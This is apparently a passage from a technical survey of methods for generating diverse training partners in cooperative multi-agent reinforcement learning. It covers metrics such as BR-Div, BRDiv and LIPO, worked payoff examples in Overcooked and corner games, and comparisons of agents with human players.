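Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ZSC-Eval*, introduce BR-Div to choose test partners from a large pool of candidates. They pair each candidate with its best response and count how often the response does certain things, such as picking up a dish or putting an onion in the pot. The counts form a vector θᵢ for each response. BR-Div is the determinant of the matrix whose entries are the dot products θᵢ · θⱼ. For two responses, this is

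(θ₁ · θ₁)(θ₂ · θ₂) − (θ₁ · θ₂)².

Suppose the events are onions put in the pot and soups delivered. One response has counts of (5, 0), so it only fills the pot, and another has (0, 5), so it only delivers. Each has a dot product of 25 with itself, and their dot product with each other is 0, so the score is 25 × 25 − 0 = 625. If the second response instead has counts of (5, 1), its dot product is 26 with itself and 25 with the first response. The score drops to 25 × 26 − 25² = 25 because both responses mostly fill the pot.

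Geometrically, the score is the squared area of the parallelogram that the two vectors span, or the squared volume if there are more than two. It depends on the lengths of the vectors as well as the angle between them. If every count doubles, perhaps because the games last twice as long, the score for two responses rises sixteenfold even though there is no new kind of response. Responses with counts of (20, 0) and (20, 4) are nearly the same, but they score 6,400, ten times as much as the pair who divide the work completely. Scaling each vector to length 1 would remove the effect of length. The pair who divide the work would then score 1, and the near-duplicates about 0.04.

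The determinant is also 0 whenever one vector is a linear combination of the others. With only two kinds of event, any three responses score 0, even if one fills the pot, one delivers and one does both. Wang, Zhang and colleagues saw something like this when they picked sets of 2 to 15 partners from 176 candidates in the Coordination Ring kitchen. The score rose with the size of the set and then fell, and they suggest this was probably because the larger sets included correlated partners. They warn that only scores for sets of equal size are comparable.

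The same experiment compared BR-Div with partner diversity, which is the same determinant calculated from the partners' own event counts. At equal set sizes, BR-Div chose partners with more varied best responses, which is hardly surprising because it maximises that quantity. The event records are more informative. In Coordination Ring, the partners chosen by BR-Div used the counters more often, and in the Asymmetric Coordination kitchen they also delivered soup on both sides. A teammate would probably have to take these differences into account. But the researchers didn't train ego agents on the two kinds of set, so the comparison doesn't show which would make the better training population.

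BR-Div is a behavioural measure applied to the responses, and it shares some weaknesses with the measures that compare partners. In a narrow kitchen where both cooks have to circulate the same way, the responses to a clockwise and an anticlockwise cook may involve the same number of onions, dishes and soups. BR-Div then gives the pair a score of 0, although swapping the responses would cause collisions. BRDiv would detect the problem because the returns would fall after the swap. BR-Div can also score two responses as different when both work equally well with either partner. For example, one might pass onions across a counter and the other carry them round, so their event counts would differ.

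### How well does BRDiv predict performance?

Rahman and colleagues tested BRDiv in three two-player games. Cooperative Reaching is a version of the corner game in which two opposite corners give a reward of 1 and the other two give 0.75. Level-Based Foraging is the game with three objects, scattered on a six-by-six grid, and both players have to help pick up each one. In Simple Cooking, two chefs share a ring of ten spaces around a table. They have to chop a tomato, blend a carrot, put both on a plate and carry the plate to the serving counter. They get a reward of 0.25 for each of these four steps.

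The rival methods were TrajeDi with five settings of its discount, Any-Play, and a baseline that trained each partner without a diversity bonus. Every method generated four partners for Cooperative Reaching, six for Level-Based Foraging and eight for Simple Cooking, and the researchers repeated each run with five random seeds. Training took 16 million timesteps in Cooperative Reaching and 200 million in the other games.

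Their ego agent used an existing algorithm, PLASTIC Policy, which estimates which of its training partners a new partner resembles and draws on the best responses to them. This choice probably helps BRDiv, because an agent that works from a library of best responses depends heavily on how many different ones the library contains, whereas an agent trained afresh with the whole population might learn a general habit of following.

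The ego agents then met two groups of unseen partners. The first group was handwritten programs: 11 for Cooperative Reaching, 10 for Level-Based Foraging and 12 for Simple Cooking. The second was partners generated by the competing methods, including partners from the same method with a different seed.

In Cooperative Reaching and Level-Based Foraging, BRDiv's ego agents earned significantly more than all their rivals with both groups. When paired with the 21 handwritten partners, they beat the baseline that had no diversity bonus in all but three cases. The BRDiv agents' returns also varied less between seeds. The rival methods sometimes found a population with a high BRDiv score by chance, and sometimes ended up with several partners going to the same corner.

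Across the populations, the correlation between BRDiv score and return with the handwritten partners was 0.7664 in Cooperative Reaching and 0.7961 in Level-Based Foraging, so the score accounted for roughly 60% of the variation in returns. That is a strong relationship for a score that a developer can calculate before the ego agent meets any new partners. Some of it may come from skill, because BRDiv gives the diagonal so much weight that a population of better players scores higher even if it is no more varied. The paper doesn't report the correlation within a single method, which would show whether BRDiv can distinguish populations produced by the same training procedure.

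A bigger limitation is that the researchers chose the test partners. In Level-Based Foraging, six of the ten handwritten partners each follow a different one of the six possible orders, so a population that covers all six is bound to do well. In Cooperative Reaching, two of the eleven partners go only to the corners that give a reward of 0.75. Partners trained purely for reward have good reason to neglect those corners. Real partners might neglect them too, and then a population that covered them would have less of an advantage.

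The correlation could even be negative with different test partners. Suppose everyone the ego agent meets in the ordinary corner game goes to D. A training population of four partners who all go to D has a BRDiv score of 4, but it produces an ego agent that earns 1. The population with two routes to A and one partner each for B and C has a score of 24, but it may produce an ego agent that earns 0. The reported correlations are evidence about partners who are spread over the conventions roughly as the handwritten ones are, and people or other developers' agents may not be.

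Even in Cooperative Reaching, BRDiv's agents weren't the best with every partner. Two of the exceptions were a partner that heads for the corner nearest the ego agent and one that walks towards the ego agent. Rahman and colleagues class these as less competent partners, but BRDiv's agents may have fallen short with them because they are followers. An ego agent that has learned to wait and see where its partner is going may hesitate when its partner is doing the same, while one that always goes to the same corner would do fine.

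BRDiv tends to keep followers out of the training population. If a perfect follower replaces the partner that goes to D in the population of four specialists, the follower earns 1 with every response, and the population's score falls from 28 to 22 at best. That is lower than the 24 for a population that includes a second route to A. Excluding followers is reasonable if the goal is to cover best responses, because any decisive response suits a follower. But people often adjust to their teammates, and an agent that has met only inflexible partners has had no practice at taking the lead.

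### Partners who play badly

In Simple Cooking, BRDiv's ego agents earned less reward with the handwritten partners than its rivals' ego agents did. BRDiv's agents also struggled with some of the partners that other methods generated.

Many of these test partners were far from optimal, since each handwritten chef did only part of the job. Six of them processed ingredients and then stood by an empty counter, and one of those six also acted at random a quarter of the time. The other six moved processed food to the plate or the serving counter, and three of those took it straight to the serving counter without looking for the plate. A good teammate for such a chef has to notice which tasks the chef leaves undone and do them.

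BRDiv's training partners gave the ego agent little practice at this. Paired with their own best responses, they finished the dish in 17 to 20 timesteps. Any-Play's partners took 30 to 35, and TrajeDi's took between 53 and 233 at the three middle discount settings. Some of these slower partners repeatedly put an item on a counter and picked it up again, or stopped working altogether. Rahman and colleagues think such partners prepared the ego agent to finish the job alone. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by adding weak partners to BRDiv's population.

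BRDiv's formula penalizes weak partners. In a population of four, each return on the diagonal counts seven times, so a partner whose best possible return drops from 1 to 0.6 lowers the population's score by 2.8 points. BRDiv also has no term that rewards a range of skill. Two cooks who follow the same plan, one reliably and one carelessly, may count as only superficially different if the best response to both is to stick to the plan.

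This is a serious limitation for agents that will work with people, because people forget plates, walk into each other and change their minds. Rahman and colleagues' feasibility condition doesn't exclude such partners, because a person can meet a modest threshold and still make many mistakes. They give the example of a pick-up soccer game, where two players who both like to be strikers may range from amateur to professional, and acknowledge that BRDiv can't discover this kind of diversity.

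Other experiments also suggest that the best players don't necessarily make the best training partners. Strouse and colleagues' agents made less than half as many deliveries with a human proxy when they had practised only with fully trained partners. *ROTATE* (Wang, Nativi and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that repeatedly generates a new partner that the current ego agent handles badly, while also rewarding the partner for playing well with its own best response. Putting more weight on this reward made the training partners more cooperative and raised returns during training, but returns with unseen partners were highest at intermediate weights.

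One remedy that takes little extra effort is to include snapshots of partners from earlier in training, as Strouse and colleagues do. Jing and colleagues keep five checkpoints of every partner they generate with BRDiv. Wang, Zhang and colleagues add earlier versions of their chosen partners to the test set, using versions that score about half as high. This widens the range of skill, but a half-trained network doesn't necessarily make the mistakes a person would.

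### Later comparisons

BRDiv has done less well in later experiments. Wang, Nativi and colleagues, who include Rahman, tested it in Level-Based Foraging and five Overcooked kitchens, with 9 to 13 unseen partners per game, some of them generated by BRDiv itself. BRDiv's ego agents did comparatively poorly, and CoMeDi, from *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, was the strongest existing method. Wang, Nativi and colleagues attribute part of BRDiv's weakness to its objective, which can reward partners for becoming impossible to work with.

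*JaxAHT* (2026) reports a more tightly controlled comparison on two versions of Level-Based Foraging, two Overcooked kitchens and a small version of Hanabi. Most methods had 140 possible combinations of training settings in each game, and the settings were chosen using a separate set of partners. All the methods that generate partners had the same training budget, and the same kind of ego agent then learned from each population. No method was best in every game. The strongest overall were ROTATE, CoMeDi and Fictitious Co-Play, which uses random seeds and snapshots instead of a diversity metric. TrajeDi was also surprisingly competitive. The paper suggests that earlier comparisons may have controlled less carefully for computing power.

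These results are consistent with the correlations in the two simpler games, because a population can have a high BRDiv score for its size and still lack weak partners or important conventions. But they make it hard to argue that a developer should always maximise best-response diversity. The choice of test partners also matters, because some of those in *JaxAHT* came from ordinary self-play, which is also how Fictitious Co-Play generates its training partners.

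Researchers also can't calculate exact best responses in games of this size, so they approximate them with reinforcement learning, and the approximations can be poor. In *JaxAHT*, agents trained with varied populations sometimes earned more with a test partner than the response trained for that partner. A partner that is merely hard to learn with can then look incompetent, because the score on the diagonal is too low.

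The numbers off the diagonal can also mislead. Two partners may follow the same convention, but if the response to one is brittle, a small change in timing could make it fail with the other. The matrix would then appear to show two conventions when there is only one. To address this, *JaxAHT* trains a classifier to recognise each partner-response pair from recorded games. In Coordination Ring, the pairs formed largely separate clusters, which the paper takes to confirm that the partners behave differently. But six partners who take different routes to the same corner would also form separate clusters, and a brittle response to one route could fail with the other five.

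## When does incompatibility between partners mislead?

BRDiv is one of several methods that search for incompatible partners, meaning partners who do well with their own teammates but badly with each other's. These methods don't reward partners merely for taking different routes, and in the plain corner game they find all four corners. But low cross-play return is an imperfect sign that partners need different responses, which is what a developer wants. The methods can penalise partners who need different responses but still get along fairly well. They can also reward partners who need the same response but have learned to fail together on purpose.

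### What low cross-play return shows

*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* makes the case for incompatibility by imagining a developer who adds conventions to a population one at a time. The population's score is the average return that deployment partners would earn with whichever of its conventions suits them best. Adding convention n raises this score by at least

p(n) × [J(n, n) − the highest J(n, m) over the existing conventions m],

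where p(n) is the probability of meeting a partner who follows n. If the population already covers corners A and B, a partner bound for C makes the bracket 1 − 0 = 1, and a second route to A makes it 1 − 1 = 0. The developer doesn't know p(n), so the training objective leaves it out and keeps the bracket, which is self-play return minus cross-play return.

Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul (2023), in *Generating Diverse Cooperative Agents by Learning Incompatible Policies*, built a method called LIPO around the same idea. Each member of a LIPO population is a pair of players who train together, and member i learns to maximise

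J(i, i) − λ × the highest J(i, j) over the other members j,

where the weight λ sets how much incompatibility matters.

The paper also proves that incompatible policies can't be similar. *Learning to Coordinate with Anyone* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2023) extends the theorem to an ego agent and its partners. It calls two partners ε-similar if, with any given teammate, swapping one partner for the other changes the probability of each possible course of the game by at most a fraction ε. The expected return is the sum of each course's return times its probability. If no return is negative, changing every probability by at most a fraction ε changes the sum by at most the same fraction. An ego agent that earns 10 with one partner must therefore earn at least 9 with any partner that is 0.1-similar to the first. If it earns 8 with another partner, the two partners are not 0.1-similar.

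Partners who behave differently can still be fully compatible, like the players who take different routes to corner A. LIPO therefore doesn't include separate members for superficial differences. Charakorn and colleagues do see some use for such variation, so they add an optional reward, similar to the one in Any-Play, that makes each member vary its own behaviour. In a rendezvous game with four landmarks, four LIPO members found all the landmarks with or without this reward, but took more varied paths with it.

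Incompatibility has a clear advantage over behavioural measures in a game called Blind Bandits. Two players each choose left or right several times without seeing the other's choices. Many conventions lead to a payoff of S and are compatible with each other, while only one leads to a payoff of G, and it is incompatible with the S conventions. A method that rewards different action distributions usually found only S conventions, because there are more ways to vary them. The cross-play method in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* learned an S convention first. With a weight of 1 on cross-play, any further S convention was then worth S − S = 0, while the G convention was still worth G, so the second partner consistently learned the G convention.

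The theorem shows only that incompatible partners behave differently. To conclude that they need different responses, a developer has to look at the returns. If a partner earns 8 with its own response and 6 with the response to another partner, the second response isn't the best one for it. The same would be true if it earned 7.9 or 0. A larger shortfall means that more return is lost if the right response is missing, but it isn't better proof that the partners need different responses. LIPO and BRDiv still reward larger shortfalls, which can lead them to leave out a response that the ego agent needs.

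### A game with partial compatibility

Rahman, Cui and Stone show the problem in Weighted Cooperative Reaching, a version of the corner game in which players who go to different corners may still earn something. These are the payoffs:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 10 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| **B** | 0 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| **C** | 6 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| **D** | 6 | 6 | 0 | 8 |

The best response to each player is still to go to the same corner, so an ego agent has four responses to learn. A population with one partner for each corner has the payoff table as its cross-play matrix. The alternative is a population in which two partners go to A and two go to B. Here α is the weight on incompatibility:

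| | One partner for each corner | A twice, B twice |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the diagonal | 36 | 40 |
| Sum of the other entries | 48 | 40 |
| LIPO | 36 − 48α | 40 − 40α |
| BRDiv | 36 + 120α | 40 + 160α |

The second population has a higher diagonal and a lower sum elsewhere, so it scores higher under both metrics for every positive α. The gap is 4 + 8α under LIPO and 4 + 40α under BRDiv, so raising the weight α widens it. A second partner at A is entirely compatible with the first but scores 0 with both partners at B. A partner at C earns 6 with every partner at A or B, and this moderate compatibility adds up to a larger penalty.

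An ego agent trained with the second population learns to go to A or B. With a partner going to C, it earns 6 instead of the 8 it could have earned. If deployment partners are spread evenly over the corners and the agent can tell where each is going, it averages 8, compared with 9 for an agent that has learned all four responses. The loss shrinks when partners are less consistent. With a partner who goes to C 55% of the time and to each other corner 15% of the time, going to C earns 6.2 and going to A earns 5.7. The loss is modest, and it disappears if no real partner favours C or D, but it shows that a population with a perfectly optimised diversity score can leave out two of the game's four responses.

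Rahman and colleagues report the same failure in a simpler game with three actions. Under LIPO, a population that covers all three actions scores 22 − 16α, while one that covers the first action once and the second twice scores 22 − 12α.

The verdict on LIPO depends on which cross-play returns its objective subtracts. Rahman and colleagues subtract the returns with all the other partners, but Charakorn and colleagues subtract only the highest. Suppose one of the two partners at A switches to C. Under the sum, its objective changes from 10 − 10α to 8 − 18α, which is always worse. Under the maximum, it changes from 10 − 10λ to 8 − 6λ, which is better once λ exceeds 1/2. The spare partner at B then also gains by switching to D, and the population covers all four corners.

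So LIPO in its original form can solve this game, but only for a limited range of λ. When λ is above 4/3, 8 − 6λ is negative, and the partner at C would score higher by never reaching a corner. (These figures count the return of each mixed pair once. If both orders are added, the two limits are halved.) If matching at C and D gives a return of c instead of 8, λ has to be between (10 − c)/4 and c/6. At c = 7 the range is 0.75 to 1.17, and it shrinks to nothing as c falls to 6. A developer who doesn't already know the payoffs would have trouble choosing a λ in that range. BRDiv doesn't have this limitation, because its formula counts every entry in the matrix.

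### Minimum coverage sets and L-BRDiv

Rahman and colleagues propose a different target, the minimum coverage set. A coverage set is a set of policies that contains at least one best response to every possible partner, and it is minimum if removing any policy would leave some partner without one. In the weighted corner game, the four policies that each walk to a fixed corner form a minimum coverage set. If the training population includes, for each policy in that set, a partner to whom that policy is the best response, the ego agent can learn every response it needs. It still has to work out which one to use with its current partner.

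Those four policies would be unnecessary if the agent could watch its partner and follow without losing time. Rahman and colleagues hide the partner from the agent during each game, so the agent can rely only on the rewards it receives at the end.

Their algorithm, L-BRDiv, looks for K partners and K responses. Let Cᵢⱼ again be the return of partner i with the response to partner j. L-BRDiv maximises the sum of the diagonal, Cᵢᵢ, subject to two constraints for every pair of different partners:

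Cᵢᵢ ≥ Cᵢⱼ + τ and Cᵢᵢ ≥ Cⱼᵢ + τ.

The first constraint requires partner i to do better with its own response than with the response to j, by at least a small margin τ. The second requires the response to i to do better with i than with j, by the same margin. Two partners at A violate both, because 10 is less than 10 + τ. The four-corner population satisfies both for any τ up to 2, since the closest comparison is between 8 and 6.

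To enforce the constraints, L-BRDiv gives each of them a multiplier, a weight that changes during training. It adds these terms to the sum of the diagonal:

Σ aᵢⱼ (Cᵢᵢ − τ − Cᵢⱼ) + Σ bᵢⱼ (Cᵢᵢ − τ − Cⱼᵢ).

Training updates the policies to raise the total and the multipliers to lower it, though the multipliers can't go below 0. If two partners are too similar, a bracket is negative, so its multiplier grows and training pushes the policies apart more strongly. Once the gap exceeds τ, the bracket turns positive and the multiplier shrinks. Rahman and colleagues found that all the multipliers eventually fell to 0. BRDiv amounts to fixing every multiplier at the same value throughout training, so it keeps pushing partners to become less compatible even when they are already distinct.

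The second constraint is stricter than the definition of a coverage set, and it may exclude weak partners. Suppose a strong cook earns 10 with a teammate who shares the work and 8 with one who does everything, while a weak cook earns 2 and 6 with the same teammates. The two cooks need different responses, so a coverage set must include both responses. But the response to the weak cook earns 6 with the weak cook and 8 with the strong one, which breaks the second constraint. L-BRDiv would have to leave out one of the cooks, even though BRDiv's results in Simple Cooking suggest that practice with weak partners is valuable.

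Rahman and colleagues compared L-BRDiv with BRDiv and LIPO in four games, with four random seeds for each method. The ego agents all used RL², an algorithm that lets an agent keep its memory across several rounds of a game, so it can learn about its partner from earlier rewards. The ego agents then played with scripted partners.

| Game | Responses in the minimum coverage set | Found by L-BRDiv | Ego agent's return, compared with BRDiv and LIPO |
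|---|---|---|---|
| Three-action matrix game | 3 | 3 | Significantly higher |
| Cooperative Reaching | 4 | 4 | About the same |
| Weighted Cooperative Reaching | 4 | 4 | Significantly higher |
| Level-Based Foraging | 6 | 4 in one run, 5 in three | Significantly higher |

In the matrix game, the rival methods found only two responses, as the calculation predicts. In Weighted Cooperative Reaching, only L-BRDiv found all four. In Cooperative Reaching, players who go to different corners earn nothing, and every method found all the corners. BRDiv's ego agents did slightly better there, perhaps because L-BRDiv's and LIPO's partners sometimes wandered away from their destinations, which made those methods' ego agents less decisive.

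In Level-Based Foraging, no method found all six orders for collecting the objects, although L-BRDiv came closest. Six of the eight scripted partners in this test each follow a different order, which favours methods that find more orders. The earlier test of BRDiv also had six such partners.

These experiments gave all three methods an advantage by setting K to the true size of the minimum coverage set in each game (3, 4, 4 and 6), a size nobody knows for a kitchen. For LIPO and BRDiv, Rahman and colleagues also chose the weight α partly by checking how many of the known responses each setting discovered. LIPO usually needed a small weight, because larger ones produced partners who did badly even with their own teammates. L-BRDiv doesn't need this weight, but its margin τ, which sets how much better a response must be before it counts as a separate one, also differed from game to game.

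### Preparing for every possible partner

A coverage set must contain a best response to every possible policy. A finite set can do this, even though a player can choose corner A with any probability from 0 to 1 and so has infinitely many policies. When an agent picks its corner at random, its expected return is an average of the returns from the separate corners, so always choosing the best corner does at least as well. The four fixed destinations therefore include a best response to every mixture of corners. Rahman and colleagues note that in any game with finitely many states and actions, the set of all deterministic policies is a finite coverage set.

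Finite sets can still be unmanageable. If a kitchen had only 100 possible states, an agent that chose one of six actions in each would have 6¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies, which is more than 10⁷⁷. In principle, a developer could shrink this set by checking each policy in turn and keeping it if, with at least one partner, it does at least as well as every other policy in the set. But finding such a partner, or showing that none exists, is itself an optimisation problem, and nobody can solve it that many times. L-BRDiv therefore searches for only K members of the set, favouring those that earn high returns with their partners.

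Even the minimum coverage set can be enormous, because some possible partners are very strange. For example, a cook in Overcooked might stand still for ten steps and then help only if its teammate has just made a particular sequence of ten moves. The game has six actions, so there are 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, versions of this cook. The teammate can't tell which sequence the cook requires and can perform only one in those ten steps. If the cook's help is worth having, a coverage set needs about 60 million responses for these partners alone.

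Taken literally, preparing for every possible partner means preparing for all of these cooks. Rahman and colleagues accept something close to this in principle, arguing against excluding partners who sabotage the game because real teammates might do it. However, they set up their own experiments so that such partners couldn't arise. A developer with room for 4 or 32 partners has to leave out nearly all of the strange cooks. Most developers wouldn't regret this, but the choice depends on a judgement about which partners are likely.

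### Partners who fail on purpose

Training for low cross-play return can produce cooks that sabotage unfamiliar partners. A pair can learn a handshake, such as putting a plate in an odd place, and one player can then stop working if the other doesn't respond. This lowers the pair's self-play return by almost nothing but ruins every other pairing. *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi* (2023) found that policies trained for low scores in mixed teams learned to identify whether they were in one, and some deliberately played useless cards to end the game.

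Charakorn and colleagues acknowledge that LIPO encourages its agents to act against anyone who behaves differently, which would make them poor teammates for people. They suggest that the agents may still be good training partners, because an ego agent trained with them would learn to comply with whatever its partner is doing. That may work when the partner's preference is visible, such as a favourite recipe. A secret handshake is much harder to learn, because the ego agent has to perform it by chance before it receives any reward. With six actions, a random agent would produce a given sequence of three moves once in 216 attempts on average.

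CoMeDi, the method in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, tries to remove the incentive for sabotage. It trains conventions one after another, and each new convention n maximises

J(n, n) − α J(n, m) + β J_M(n, m),

where m is the existing convention most compatible with n, and J_M is the return from what the paper calls mixed-play. In a mixed-play game, the players' actions come at random from self-play and cross-play until a randomly chosen moment. Training ignores this part. From then on, n plays with itself and learns to earn as much reward as it can. A failed handshake therefore no longer tells a player that it is in a cross-play game, and if it sabotages the game, it may lose reward that counts in its favour.

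The researchers tested this in Balance Beam, where two players on a line of five positions earn reward by landing on the same one and lose heavily if either steps off the end. The first convention suited a scripted partner who leaned to the right, so the second ought to suit one who leaned to the left. The table shows how the second convention changed with the weight β on mixed-play:

| β | Self-play return | Cross-play return with the first convention | Cross-play games in which a player stepped off | Return with the left-leaning partner |
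|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.616 | −0.392 | 16% | 1.128 |
| 0.25 | 1.808 | 0.096 | 0% | 1.272 |
| 0.5 | 2.000 | 0.200 | 0% | 1.384 |
| 1 | 1.904 | 0.632 | 0% | 1.232 |

The convention with the lowest cross-play return was the least useful with the left-leaning partner. As β rose to 0.5, the second convention became more compatible with the first and worked better with the partner it was meant to suit. At β = 1, the correction went too far, and the second convention produced exactly the same play as the first in 24% of cross-play games.

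CoMeDi also did well with people. In Overcooked's Coordination Ring kitchen, 25 people played with four agents. The agent trained with CoMeDi's conventions scored 3.68 on average, compared with 2.48 for an otherwise similar agent trained without mixed-play, 2.24 for one trained with a behavioural diversity measure and 2.08 for a self-play agent. The same people averaged 3.25 with an expert human partner. The gap between the first two agents suggests that training with less hostile partners produces a better teammate, at least in this kitchen.

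However, the population didn't closely match human play. The researchers trained a classifier to identify which of CoMeDi's eight conventions each situation in these games most resembled. It gave one convention a probability above 50% in 2,349 of 5,000 observations. Half of those matched the first convention, which came from ordinary self-play, and almost none matched three of the others. Twenty of the 25 people followed the first convention more than any other, so most of the search for incompatible conventions went into finding ways of playing that these people rarely or never used. The other five mostly followed the third or the eighth, which a single self-play partner wouldn't have covered.

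### Diversity, specialisation and overfitness

Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul (2024), in *Diversity Is Not All You Need*, separate the useful part of incompatibility from the harmful part. They use a version of Overcooked in which cooks can make several salads, and they describe each game by the recipe that the cooks complete. They measure three properties of a training population:

- Diversity is the entropy of the recipes completed by the whole population.
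- Specialisation is minus the average entropy of the recipes completed by each partner, so it is highest, at 0, when every partner always makes the same dish.
- Overfitness is 1 minus the success rate of the partners when they play with an oracle generalist, an ideal teammate who can work with any reasonable partner.

Here is how three made-up populations would score in a kitchen with six recipes:

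| Population | Diversity | Specialisation | Overfitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six cooks, each with a different recipe | 1.79 | 0 | 0 |
| Six cooks who pick a recipe at random in each game | 1.79 | −1.79 | 0 |
| Six cooks, each with a different recipe and a secret handshake | 1.79 | 0 | Close to 1 |

Diversity alone doesn't distinguish these populations. Specialisation identifies the random cooks, as the partners' average entropy did in the corner game, and overfitness separates the ordinary specialists from those that use handshakes.

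In the paper's experiments, ego agents were less robust when their training partners were either unspecialised or overfit. Specialisation may help because an ego agent paired with a cook who will make anything can practise its favourite recipe and neglect the rest, which it can't do with a cook who insists on onions.

Partners trained for low cross-play return were diverse and specialised, but overfit. Adding mixed-play made them less overfit, but they sometimes lost their specialisation. This fits what happened in Balance Beam, where too much mixed-play made the second convention behave more like the first.

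*Diversity Is Not All You Need* proposes a remedy called SpecTRL, which trains a new partner alongside each original one. The new partner earns reward only if the two cook successfully, so it learns to nudge the original towards its preferred dish. It then replaces the original in the training population. A second version also trains the new partner to imitate the original's actions. That version removed the overfitness while keeping the diversity, and the paper reports that the resulting populations produced more robust ego agents than the original populations did.

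Describing a game by its recipe ignores where the players stand and who gives way, as does BR-Div's counting of events. Overfitness also depends on the oracle, because a partner with a sensible convention that the oracle hasn't learned would fail when paired with it and count as overfit. In a salad kitchen, a researcher can build a good oracle by listing the recipes, but an oracle for an open-ended task would need the skill that the training is supposed to produce.

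Searching for incompatible partners, as LIPO does, also doesn't guarantee one specialist for each recipe. In one LIPO run with eight partners, two preferred tomato and carrot salad and two preferred chopped lettuce. None specialised in chopped carrot, and the only partner that made it also made the other three single-ingredient dishes. The repeated preferences may come from imperfect training, or from partners that make the same dish in incompatible ways.

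### What later methods change

Some later methods still search for incompatible partners but need less real play or handle larger teams. *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (Loo, Trivedi and Meghjani, 2025) trains a model to predict how the game will unfold, then uses it to simulate self-play from situations that first arose in cross-play. This discourages sabotage without separate mixed-play games. The amount of real play needed grows in proportion to the population, rather than faster as in earlier methods, and the partners are about as diverse. *n-LIPO* (Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul, 2025) extends LIPO to teams of more than two. More efficient training makes room for more partners, but which ones are added still depends on the objective.

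Other methods compare each new partner with the current ego agent instead of with the rest of the population. Yuan and colleagues' Macop alternates between generating partners that the ego agent handles badly and training the agent to handle them. It stops when it can find no more, so nobody has to choose the population size in advance. In the weighted corner game, an ego agent that had learned A and B would earn 6 with a partner at C, and a response made for that partner would earn 8, a third more. Macop keeps a new response if it beats the existing ones by more than a set percentage, so it would keep this one at any threshold below 33%. Macop can therefore stop while the ego agent still handles some partners badly, either because the search missed them or because the improvement fell short of the threshold. Across eight scenarios, Macop improved average performance by nearly 20% over several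 rival methods.

Loo and colleagues' ROTATE generates partners that maximise the ego agent's regret, the return it loses by not playing the best response. If the ego agent knows A and B, a second partner at A has a regret of 0 and a partner at C has a regret of 2, so regret reveals the missing corner despite partial compatibility. But a partner with a secret handshake could have a regret of 10, so a method based on regret also needs a way to discourage sabotage.

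One way to avoid partners that sabotage the game is to limit which partners the search can produce. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Adversarial Training and Generative Models* describes GOAT, a method that searches for difficult partners only among those a generative model can produce. The model is frozen, so the search can't push it towards sabotage, and the paper reports state-of-the-art results with real people in Overcooked. The generative model learns from an existing population of partners, so the search probably can't find conventions far from that population.

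## Do generated partners cover the people an agent will meet?

Researchers can check a population of simulated partners against people in two ways. They can record real players and see whether the simulated partners behave like them. They can also train ego agents with several populations and see whether the agents trained with populations that have higher diversity scores do better with people.

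The two checks can give different results, because partners don't have to resemble people to be useful. In the corner game, a simulated partner may head for corner A faster than any person would and still teach the ego agent how to play with people who like A. But a population of lifelike partners who all go to A prepares the agent poorly for a person who goes to B.

### Early tests with people

Carroll and colleagues trained some Overcooked agents by self-play and others in populations that learned together. These agents did very well with each other, but they did significantly worse with a model of human play than agents trained to work with that model. A planning algorithm also did better when it took human behaviour into account, but only if it had the exact model it was playing with.

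So partners who have settled on one way of playing don't cover human play. The results are weaker evidence about varied populations because, as Strouse and colleagues point out, agents that learn together in a cooperative game tend to become alike.

To test Fictitious Co-Play with people, Strouse and colleagues recruited 114 participants, who each played 20 one-minute games across five kitchens. Teams with a Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered significantly more soups than teams with a self-play agent, an agent from a jointly trained population, or an agent trained with an imitation of human players. Participants also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent to each of the others. An agent can therefore learn to work with people without any human data.

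The comparison doesn't show that the simulated partners covered the ways people play, because the agent trained on human data had very little of it. The researchers recorded five games per kitchen and set aside half the data to build the human proxy for their tests.

*Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested agents with 80 people in two kitchens. One of them, Multi-strategy Counter, is harder because it offers both onion and tomato soup, and a wrong ingredient can ruin the dish. In that kitchen, an agent trained with an imitation of human players outscored the agents trained directly with simulated populations, including Fictitious Co-Play. A simulated population that is good enough for one recipe may lack habits that matter when there are two.

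### Do simulated partners behave like people?

Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) give a detailed comparison in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*. They use Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. In their cooperative version, the ego agent controls the main engine and its partner controls the side thrusters, so neither can land alone.

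Simmons and colleagues give their partners human-like limits instead of rewarding them for being different. On average, a partner sees the game 80 to 110 milliseconds late, takes another 60 to 80 to press a key, and then must wait 120 to 150 before starting another input. It also doesn't detect small changes in speed and tilt. The population's variety comes from differences in each partner's delays and sensitivity.

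To see whether the limits made the partners more lifelike, the researchers asked 20 people to fly ten landings each. The participants came from the researchers' department and its circle of colleagues, and all were new to the game. Forty-five constrained partners and 45 unconstrained agents flew the same ten landings, also alone. Here are some of the 22 features that the researchers compared, with standard deviations in brackets:

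| | People | Constrained partners | Unconstrained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a side-thruster press (ms) | 299 (80) | 280 (98) | 47 (9) |
| Length of a main-engine press (ms) | 562 (171) | 353 (49) | 98 (42) |
| Side-thruster presses per second | 0.94 (0.25) | 1.62 (0.42) | 6.12 (2.97) |
| Time taken to correct a tilt (ms) | 286 (132) | 131 (47) | 146 (77) |
| Share of time with no control in use | 0.45 (0.08) | 0.31 (0.13) | 0.45 (0.06) |
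| Speed at the end of the flight | 0.48 (0.70) | 0.19 (0.22) | 0.00 (0.01) |
| Score | 77 (211) | 109 (50) | 286 (8) |

The unconstrained agents tap the thrusters faster than any person could. The constrained partners are much closer to people on this and most other features (15 of 22). They still correct a tilt in less than half the time people take, perhaps because they can see exactly how fast the craft is rotating and so anticipate the tilt. They also leave the controls alone less often than people do, while the unconstrained agents match people almost exactly on that feature.

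To combine the features, Simmons and colleagues use the energy distance:

E = 2 × (average distance between a person and an agent) − (average distance between two people) − (average distance between two agents).

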